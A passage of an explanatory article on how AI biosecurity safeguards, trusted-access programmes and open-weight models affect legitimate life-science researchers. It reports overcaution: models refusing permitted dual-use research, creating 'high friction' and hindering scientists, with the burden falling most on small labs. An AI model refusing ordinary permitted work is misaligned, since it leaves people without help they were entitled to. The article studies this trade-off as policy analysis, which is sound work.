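The safeguards' effect can therefore look small on average and still be large for some scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for both versions of the company's current model, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2. On a general test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But most of the test's tasks may have nothing to do with the restricted subjects. For protein design, Anthropic published a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2, so readers can't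 tell how much the public safeguards hinder scientists in that field.

### Trusted access for researchers

AI companies try to reduce these drawbacks through trusted access, a form of managed access in which a general-purpose model gives vetted users fuller answers than it gives the public.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology work. By default, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may concern laboratories with confidential results. Anthropic says a planned system will let the data stay on the customer's infrastructure and run automated checks there.

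OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. One of its several access routes gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the company still blocks content associated with weaponisation. This is close to SecureBio's proposal, which would open a middle set of questions to verified scientists and refuse a narrower set to everyone.

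OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's main models. An applicant organisation has to prove its identity and describe a research purpose that fits its mission. It also answers questions about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees access. Approved organisations must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse.

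OpenAI runs a separate access programme for GPT‑Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company first offered the model to qualified business customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI also covers the cost of access for selected biodefence developers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

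These conditions suit a pharmaceutical company better than a three-person laboratory, which would struggle to divide sensitive duties among its employees. An independent scientist may have no organisation that can apply. Trusted access can therefore relieve large institutions of much of the burden of refusals while leaving it in place for people who have fewer alternatives.

Identity is also easier to verify than intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Scientific credentials evidently cannot replace continued monitoring. SecureBio adds that users might share their login details and that institutions differ in how well they supervise staff.

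### Do refusals matter if open-weight models answer?

No open-weight model in the BioTIER study refused even half of the restricted questions. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by only about four months. It concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. A company whose models refuse strictly might then inconvenience honest scientists while malicious users turned to an open-weight model instead.

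One reply is that a four-month delay can be useful. Refusals withhold abilities that the newest closed models have and open-weight models lack. Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". If that is right, refusing such a user prevents uplift until an open-weight model catches up, and defenders can use the time to improve DNA screening or prepare treatments. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and the four-month figure measures general ability, so the lead in biology may be longer or shorter.

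Companies can also monitor the users of closed models, which is how Anthropic could block the scientists it was worried about. This monitoring gives someone with harmful intentions a reason to avoid the most capable models, even if their safeguards are imperfect.

SecureBio does not conclude that companies should abandon refusals. It wants developers to agree on a minimum standard, so that users gain nothing by switching to another model. That would be difficult for open-weight models, because users can modify them after release, and even removing the most dangerous material from their training data may not protect them for long. A common standard could also leave every model with the same weaknesses, so SecureBio recommends varied tests and regular revisions.

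Other defences do not depend on which model someone used. The Frontier Model Forum treats refusals as one of several safeguards, alongside monitoring and measures in wider society. A company that screens DNA orders, for example, can stop a dangerous order whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

The open-weight objection applies more strongly to SecureBio's dual-use set than to its highest-risk set. Refusing the highest-risk questions barely affects legitimate users, so even a few months of protection can justify it. Refusing dual-use questions hinders scientists much more, and the benefit shrinks as open-weight models become able to answer them equally well. Companies therefore have a stronger case for continuing to refuse the highest-risk questions than for maintaining a wide safety margin around the dual-use ones.
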